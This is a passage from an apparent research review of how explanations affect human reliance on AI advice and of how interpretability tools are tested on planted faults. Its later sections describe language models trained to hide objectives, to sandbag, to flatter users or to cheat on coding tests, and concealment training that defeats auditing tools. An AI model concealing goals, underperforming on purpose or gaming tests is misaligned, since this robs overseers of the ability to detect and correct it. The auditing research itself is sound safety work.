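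Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, propose that explanations failed because people had no chance to learn from them. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. With explanations, *g* against the better party was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when participants got this feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they did not.

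The idea is plausible, since feedback lets people find out which explanations accompany mistakes. But no experiment in the set varied the feedback, and the positive figure comes from only 24 effects. Nearly half of those may come from Bansal and colleagues, whose study in the meta-analysis had 11 conditions with both explanations and feedback. Their teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they did just as well with only confidence scores. A proper test would need to give some people both explanations and feedback, some only explanations, some only feedback, and some neither.

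Dividing the work between people and the AI is also promising, and it doesn't require people to judge the AI's advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave them different parts of a task had better results relative to the better party alone (p = 0.031), though this analysis was also exploratory. In a 2023 experiment from the earlier data, an AI classified each image itself unless it estimated that a person was more likely to be correct, in which case it passed the image on. The combination scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

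### Is beating both parties the right test?

The reason to demand complementary performance is that if one party does better alone than the team, an organisation that can choose freely should use that party and save the cost of the other. As AI improves, however, the test becomes harder to pass for reasons that have little to do with how well the team works, since no team can beat an AI that makes no mistakes.

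Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise four objections to treating the test for complementary performance as a gold standard. First, researchers lack a good theory of how complementary performance arises. Second, they can measure it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust today's advice. Third, the test compares the team only with its members, and usually only on accuracy, so two poor decision-makers can pass by doing slightly better together, and a good average can hide failures for some groups of patients. Fourth, the test treats a tiny gain that takes hours of work the same as a large gain that takes little work.

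They respond by giving the test a smaller role. They argue that a patient has good reason to accept a decision if a reliable process produced it. A record of complementary performance is one piece of evidence that the process is reliable, alongside others such as validation on new cases, staff training and monitoring after updates. Such a record is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always defers to a perfect AI is part of a reliable process, even though the team never beats the AI. They therefore advise regulators not to require complementary performance by law.

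A patient wants to know whether the diagnosis is likely to be right, but the hospital also has to decide whether a doctor should spend time reviewing it. If the AI is perfect, the review takes the doctor away from other patients without improving accuracy, and the failed test correctly shows that lack of improvement. The perfect AI is therefore a good argument against using the test to measure reliability, but not against using it to decide who should do the work.

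For that decision, the objection about cost matters more. Ferrario and colleagues suggest subtracting the cost from the gain:

net gain = (error of the better party − error of the team) − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement an institution would accept for each unit of cost. On beer reviews, the team with confidence scores made 5 fewer errors per 100 reviews than the AI alone. People took around 17 seconds per review, or 28 minutes per 100, so each avoided error took nearly 6 minutes of someone's time. That would be well worth the time in cancer screening, but not in sorting beer reviews. The formula does not determine λ, and institutions can reasonably disagree about it, so Ferrario and colleagues want them to report and justify their choice.

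Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. Suppose a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a severe one does 50. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 18 minor errors and 2 severe ones, while the team makes 30 errors, all minor. The AI is more accurate (98% against 97%), but its errors do 118 units of harm and the team's do 30. An experimenter who expects this kind of benefit should decide how much harm to assign to each type of error before seeing the results, because values chosen afterwards can make almost any team win.

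The law or professional rules sometimes require a person to decide, so the AI can't act alone. Human augmentation is then the right test of whether to provide the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues accept, and comparing the teams with and without explanations still shows whether to add them. If explanations raise doctors' accuracy from 75% to 80% while the AI alone would score 86%, they are worth having for as long as doctors must decide. The results should still include the AI's score, because the remaining 6-point gap is how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to decide.

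## Finding out why an explanation changed team accuracy, or did not

A team's accuracy averages over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so an explanation can change how people use the advice without changing the average. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and people respond to its advice as follows:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Team accuracy |
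|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85% | 50% | 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78% |
| With explanations | 92% | 78% | 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 22% = 78% |

In 1,000 cases, the explanations prevented 56 errors and caused 56 others, so accuracy did not change. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss both effects. Under-reliance fell from 15% to 8%, because people rejected right advice 64 times instead of 120. Over-reliance rose from 50% to 78%, because they accepted wrong advice 156 times instead of 100.

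As with the photographs of meals, the net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. With the same responses, explanations would raise team accuracy from 81.5% to 85% if the AI were right 90% of the time, but lower it from 74.5% to 71% if the AI were right 70% of the time. Two research groups could therefore report opposite results for the same explanations.

In two of the three tasks Bansal and colleagues tested, beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong, than people who saw only its confidence. On the third task, book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task unaided, so participants may have learned from the feedback to rely on the AI less.

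These comparisons rest on very few AI mistakes. Everyone saw the same items, and the AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 beer reviews, 8 of the 50 book reviews and 7 of the 20 logic questions. A few unusual items could have produced the differences, and recruiting more people would not have solved that problem.

The split also helps explain why the confidence score was hard to improve on. For both kinds of review, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half of the reviews where it was less confident. In that half, the adaptive explanations argued for both answers, and people agreed with the AI less often as a result. But accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer is easier than working out the right one.

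### Recording the answer before the advice

The share of wrong advice that people accept is an imperfect measure of the AI's influence. On a yes-or-no task, someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would still agree with about half of its wrong answers. To find out whether the advice changed anyone's mind, the experimenter has to record each person's answer before showing them the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measures based on such a record. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes they distinguish:

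| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

Over-reliance is narrower here than in the first example, because it excludes wrong answers that the person would have given anyway. The two measures are:

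relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

In the earlier example of 100 beer reviews, the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong on 13. The person kept their answer on 10 of those, so relative self-reliance is 77%. On another 15, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. The person switched to the AI's answer on 12 of those, so relative AI reliance is 80%. The other 72 reviews don't count towards either measure, because when the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, we can't tell whether they relied on it. An experiment therefore needs far more cases than these measures use.

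Reporting both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can reveal a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But their relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

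*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, directly tested whether written explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad, and it gives no evidence that they do. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a statistically significant difference.

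An explanation that makes people rely on the AI more, whether or not the AI is right, can still be useful when they trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) set out to test the hypothesis that showing explanations only when a user's trust was low would reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main views and finds little research on their validity. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice and ends up with the right answer. This is appropriate reliance under one view and beneficial under-reliance under another, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme has no name for it. Authors should report the number of cases for each combination of initial answer, advice and final answer, so that readers can calculate whichever measure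 they need.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

All these measures of reliance depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that people can't know the outcome when they decide. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong. Similarly, two identical loan applications may get the same advice, yet only one applicant repays. Following the advice would then count as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other.

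Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow whichever party is more likely to be right given what they know. Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and colleagues (2024) turned a similar idea into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideal user who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

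Suppose a person and an AI agree on 60 of 100 cases and are both right on 54 of them. The other 40 cases are disagreements on yes-or-no questions:

| | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 disagreements where the AI is confident | 16 | 4 |
| 20 disagreements where the AI is unsure | 6 | 14 |

The AI alone would score 54 + 22 = 76 and the person alone 54 + 18 = 72. The ideal user takes the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the person's answer when it is not, and scores 54 + 16 + 14 = 84. Combining the two can therefore add at most 8 points over the AI alone.

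Now suppose that real people follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements but pay no attention to its confidence, so they follow it in 15 of each 20. On average, they score 75. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal user would score if forced to follow the AI equally often. That user would follow it in all 20 confident cases and 10 of the unsure ones, for a score of 80. This separates two losses:

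reliance loss = (84 − 80) / 8 = 0.50

discrimination loss = (80 − 75) / 8 = 0.63

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The example also shows why reducing people's trust in the AI may not help. If people followed the AI in only half of the disagreements, as the ideal user does, but still ignored its confidence, their score would fall from 75 to 74. To recover the reliance loss, they would also have to learn which advice to reject.

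Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that people relied on the AI more than the ideal user would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The teams achieved only a small part of the complementary performance that was possible.

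The main calculation probably overstates the discrimination loss, because it treats the answers observed in the experiment as the full truth about each question. The ideal user in effect learns which answers were right, which nobody could do from the question and the advice. Guo and colleagues say their conclusions held in a more conservative calculation, which groups similar cases together.

They suggest that explanations should cover when the AI tends to be right, not only how it reaches its answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommended something similar on theoretical grounds.

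### When checking is possible and worth the effort

Fok and Weld's verification account would explain the many null results, because few explanations let people check the answer. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence confirming this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end with the verdict that the film is terrible.

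An explanation can mislead even someone who examines it. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, or it may give a bad reason for a right answer and lead the person to reject both. Someone who avoids the second mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people will check an AI's answer only if it is worth the effort. They argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because using the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading an argument about a logic question may be no quicker than answering the question.

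The experiment used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. With four exits, someone guessing at random would agree with wrong advice only 25% of the time. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also drew its route, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance on the AI in large mazes, which took much more effort to solve, but did not measurably reduce it in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in medium mazes too, so their theory was right about the direction of the effect but wrong about how hard a task must be before explanations help.

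The second study replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which gave the same information but were harder to follow through the maze. On both medium and large mazes, people over-relied more with written directions than with the drawn route. An exploratory analysis found no difference in over-reliance between written directions and no explanation. An explanation can therefore make checking possible but still fail to reduce over-reliance because checking takes too long.

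In a third, exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. The fourth study changed the reward instead of the explanation, and its 114 participants over-relied less when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. In the fifth study, 76 people placed a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to understand.

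These results support the cost-benefit account better than the survey of past studies supports Fok and Weld's account, because the experimenters varied the costs and rewards directly. But in these experiments, every wrong answer came with a visible error in the route. When a model gives a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis, the explanation has no such visible error, so making it quicker to read would not expose the mistake.

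*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, suggests that people use explanations and evidence differently. Participants who reported relying more on the AI tended to follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and to use its explanations more (0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, so sceptical people may have gone to the evidence first. But they are a reason to measure use of evidence and use of explanations separately.

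### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to change when people see the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI was 75% accurate at identifying which ingredient to replace.

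Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then revise it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
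| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing seems to have had the opposite effect to the explanations in the first example, since people made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI.

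Buçinca and colleagues hoped that forcing would make people engage with the explanations. The experiment can't show whether it did, because every forcing condition included explanations. Thinking about the meal for 30 seconds might have helped just as much if the AI had then given only its answer. Testing this would require a group with forcing but no explanations.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the full decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient (from 2% to 11% correct). Both they and other people improved at identifying the ingredient to remove.

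Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation is itself one of these forcing methods, so measuring reliance that way may reduce over-reliance. The effect is uncertain. An experiment on predicting re-arrest, which Ziyang Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the recommendation straight away. An experimenter can check for this effect by having one group skip the first answer and comparing the groups' final accuracy.

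### Knowing when to trust an answer that nobody can check

People can use advice well without verifying it if they have a reliable sign of when it is right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answers. The animation was over by then, so they couldn't recount the dots. They learned the right answer after each of 100 trials.

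Each person worked with one of five simulated advisers. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

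| AI's accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the most sensitive of the four equally accurate advisers, people scored 12 points above the AI alone. The fifth adviser was right much less often but just as useful, and it helped people significantly more than the first three did. So an AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will help a person.

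People still didn't use the confidence perfectly. If they had followed the fourth adviser whenever it was right and kept their own answers otherwise, they would have scored about 84% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53), assuming their errors were unrelated to the AI's. With the fifth adviser, they would have scored about 81%.

The experiment included no explanations, but it suggests that they can add the most when an AI's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is wrong, which was not the case for Bansal and colleagues' reviews. The simulated advisers differed unusually widely in how good a guide their confidence was, but Li and Steyvers found that real language models also differ considerably.

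The results also show that a team can achieve complementary performance without people checking individual answers, so the verification account doesn't cover every case. A useful confidence score doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's claim, which is about explanations.

### Checking an answer one already believes

The cost-benefit account implies that people will catch more mistakes if they have enough time and enough money at stake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people under these conditions as part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They used language models from 2023 and questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

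In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each and could discuss them with the AI. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time after the discussion, significantly less often than the AI alone. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong.

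The second study gave 106 freelancers much more opportunity to check. They saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73%.

People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people in the second wave of the study, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every right answer. A larger reward had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment, where one look at the route could reveal a mistake. In this study, people could find support for some of the AI's claims without discovering that its conclusion was wrong.

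Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the study doesn't separate that bias from the effect of the evidence itself. Wrong answers to hard questions often have some real evidence in their favour, which might also mislead a careful reader with no prior belief. A direct test would have two groups read the same sources, tell only one group the AI's answer, and compare how far each group's beliefs moved towards that answer.

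Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. The experiment is one of the five successes that Fok and Weld credit to verification. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The teams may have done well because people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest, with little verification. This doesn't explain why teams also succeeded on the experiment's other task, about long passages of text.

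### Choosing the next experiment

Splitting a result by correctness narrows down its possible causes but rarely identifies a single one. The table lists a suggested follow-up for each pattern.

| What changes when people see explanations | Possible cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| They follow more right advice and more wrong advice | The explanations persuade people regardless of the answer | Give another group equally fluent explanations with no information about the case |
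| They follow less of both | The display makes people think for themselves | Keep the delay or the first answer, but remove the explanation |
| Neither rate changes | Checking takes too much effort, or the confidence score already reveals most mistakes | Make checking quicker, raise the reward, or hide the confidence score from some groups |
| They follow more right advice and less wrong advice | The explanations help people recognise mistakes | Add wrong answers with convincing explanations, to see whether the benefit survives |

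## Testing tools on real tasks: finding hidden faults and learning from a model

Developers often want to use interpretability tools to find a model's faults before it does harm, which is a different job from predicting the model or making decisions with its advice. Testing whether the tools help real developers do this would count as application-grounded evaluation. Such a test is hard to score because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults. If a developer reports a fault, the experimenter may be unable to tell whether it is real, and if the developer reports nothing, there may have been nothing to find.

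### Planting a known fault

Researchers get around this by training a model to have a particular flaw, which they keep secret from the participants. They give the tool to only some participants, then compare how many people in each group find the flaw and how long it takes them. The experiment should also include models without the flaw, because otherwise someone who calls every model flawed would get a perfect score.

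The experimenter first has to check that the model really has the flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for models that classify images. One model sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty group, so the model could learn to look for the tag instead of the bones. Then they took X-rays that had no tag and that the model had put in another group, added the tag, and ran the model again:

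spurious score = X-rays that the model now calls pre-puberty / all X-rays tested

If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every planted signal and every group.

When experimenters deliberately train a fault into a model, they know the right answer. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, so success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

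### When people don't know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess models that identify dog breeds. A randomly chosen group learned beforehand that a model might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

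The experiment compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad produces a heatmap. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Influence functions identify the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: sound model | Warned: flawed model |
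|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, because their ratings of the flawed models never fell below the middle of the scale. Among people who had been warned, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the flawed models.

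"Ineffective" is slightly too strong for the first result. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the flawed models one point lower than the sound ones, while those without explanations rated both the same. The explanations may have made people slightly suspicious. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who were warned and saw no explanation rated the flawed models one point higher. A lower rating also doesn't show that anyone identified the fault, and a rating of 3 might not stop a hospital from using a flawed model.

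TCAV's success is limited because it scores only the concepts that someone thinks to test. When Adebayo and colleagues looked at the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not tell the flawed X-ray models from the sound ones. A developer therefore has to suspect that a model relies on the hospital tag before TCAV can confirm it.

Heatmaps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared heatmaps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the flawed model, but also between 0.46 and 0.61 for a sound model that ignored the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that the sound model was flawed.

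*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a partial defence of these methods. It measures how much information explanations contain about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, and finds a significant amount even when nobody knows the signal in advance. The two results are compatible, since people may fail to notice information that a statistical test can detect. Because the explanations contain this information, better training or a better display might help people notice it.

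### Recognising a planted trigger

Adebayo and colleagues asked for an overall judgement of each model, whereas Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to identify the fault itself. Casper's team planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in a picture made the model classify it as a bullfrog 96% of the time, and a real fork made the model classify it as a cicada 31% of the time. Four other triggers changed the style of the whole image, for example by giving it the texture of jellybeans.

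The tools tested with people generate pictures that push the model towards a chosen answer. If forks are a trigger that makes the model answer "cicada", a picture built to produce that answer should look something like a fork. For each trigger, participants saw ten such pictures and picked the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine tools had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine.

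Guessing would give the right answer 12.5% of the time. People did much better with the best tools, but none of these led them to the right answer more than half the time. People who saw the output of all nine tools did best overall, though not by a significant margin. No tool worked in general for the style triggers.

Finding a real fault would be harder than this. A developer has no list of eight candidates to choose from. The researchers also set the tools to investigate a particular wrong answer, but a developer who doesn't know that the model sometimes wrongly labels images as cicadas would have to run the tools for each of its 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues add that a planted trigger tends to be linked unusually strongly to the answer, which may make it easier to find than a natural bug.

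They also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP performed worse and less consistently than people, so they recommended continuing to test with people for now.

### The auditing game

Both of those experiments used image classifiers that are now old. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) applied the design to language models. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this objective hidden. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

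*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden fault. The teams could use behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

One of the interpretability tools was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can name, such as flattery or Python code. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the hidden objective by inspecting which features were active.

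The game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective under these conditions, but it can't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. A team that had both training data and autoencoders might have succeeded with the data alone, and the autoencoders might only have sped up its search. Teams also differ in skill and luck. The apparent importance of the training data rests on a single failure. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of what it had, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data.

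To isolate the tool's effect, the experimenter would give every team the same data and the same ability to question the model, then assign the tool at random. Four teams would still be too few. Suppose both teams with the tool succeeded and both teams without it failed. There are six ways to choose which two of the four teams get the tool, so even if the tool were useless, random assignment would give it to the two successful teams one time in six. With four teams on each side, the chance of such a perfect split would be one in 70.

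The result was less encouraging in a later game reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where a team of three to four people could not reliably tell which of five models were concealing their abilities. The game had only one team of human auditors, so it can't isolate the effect of any tool either.

### AI agents as auditors

Games with people are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned what a model is hiding can't investigate it again. Most follow-up studies have therefore used automated auditors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions about another model's activations. In automated tests, these models matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of three tasks that involved extracting a secret from a model.

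Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a much larger test, in February 2026. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways, producing 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model counted the investigation as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

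With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that work on the model's internals helped less, and their effect depended on the training. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models with the more effective concealment training.

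To show that a tool is worth having, an experimenter should compare it with the best alternative that developers already have, as well as with no tool. For example, some of the models argued against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of them, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only prompt the model. A comparison with chat alone would have made the autoencoder look like a striking success, even though the two prompting tools worked better.

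Tools also failed to help when they had found the right evidence. Some models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other investigations, a tool produced false leads, and the agent pursued them instead of asking questions that would have worked.

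People might do better or worse than the agent in both respects. An expert may recognise a clue that Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, while an agent can read thousands of feature descriptions without getting tired. AuditBench did not include human auditors, so its ranking of tools applies to that agent.

A brief search of research preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that randomly gave some people, and not others, a tool for reading a language model's internals. The study by Adebayo and colleagues may come closest, because TCAV works on a network's internal activations, but the study tested image classifiers and asked participants only for ratings. AuditBench could make such an experiment easier to run. It has 14 behaviours, so each person could audit several models, some with the tool and some without, and never see the same behaviour twice.

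### Are planted faults like natural ones?

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools find it. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each habit in separate models using seven different training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might seem to work better on one model only because that model's habit was stronger.

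The tools' success still varied greatly between training methods, and no method was the easiest for every habit and tool. The most realistic method mixed examples of the habit into the model's normal training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. It often produced habits that were harder to detect. Language models did the investigating here too, so the results may not show which models people would find hardest. But a tool's score on one set of planted faults is still a poor guide to its score on another.

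Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour may be easier to find because the model's activations can contain something that is absent from the conversation. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret while giving clues to it. An activation-reading tool can reveal the word, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. When a model misreads code because of a variable's name, however, the name is already in the prompt, along with everything else the model is processing, and nothing stands out. This would explain why, in their August 2026 experiments, tools that had done well on planted behaviour did not help predict the natural behaviour.

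Supporters sometimes reply that these tools are for generating hypotheses, which developers can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder's output had suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. In all four cases, Claude Opus could suggest the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

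That weakens the case for the tool, but four examples are too few to be conclusive. Developers who ask a language model for suggestions may get several plausible causes, and a tool that pointed to the right one would save them work. Researchers could measure this by giving all the developers the language model's suggestions and only some of them the tool, then comparing how long each group took to confirm the cause.

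### Are interpretable features more useful?

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually can't run experiments like these for every design change, so they rely on automatic scores. A common one measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts the feature's activity, as earlier scores did for neurons. The score is a reasonable guide for improving the tool if features that score well are also more useful.

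Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, checked this in October 2025 with 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three language models. Their measure of usefulness was steering, which means strengthening a feature inside the model to change what it writes. If the feature stands for cake, the model should write about cake. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (*C*), followed the user's instruction (*I*) and was fluent (*F*), and the researchers combined the ratings:

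steering score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

This average is the harmonic mean, so a single low rating lowers it sharply. A fluent response that mentions cake repeatedly but ignores the instruction scores 0, because *I* is 0.

Wang and colleagues then compared the autoencoders in pairs to see whether the more interpretable one was also better for steering. It was in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.30, which is the share of pairs where the two scores agree minus the share where they disagree. When the researchers kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's next word, steering improved by about half and the relationship with interpretability disappeared.

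Language models judged both how interpretable the features were and how well they steered, and no people took part in the study. Steering is also only one use of features, and it doesn't require anyone to understand them. Interpretability could matter more for auditing, because a developer looking for a hidden objective needs to understand the features.

The scores themselves may also be unreliable. In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a standard set of them, again without human participants. Chanin thinks two of the measures should not be used at all. At some settings, they fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

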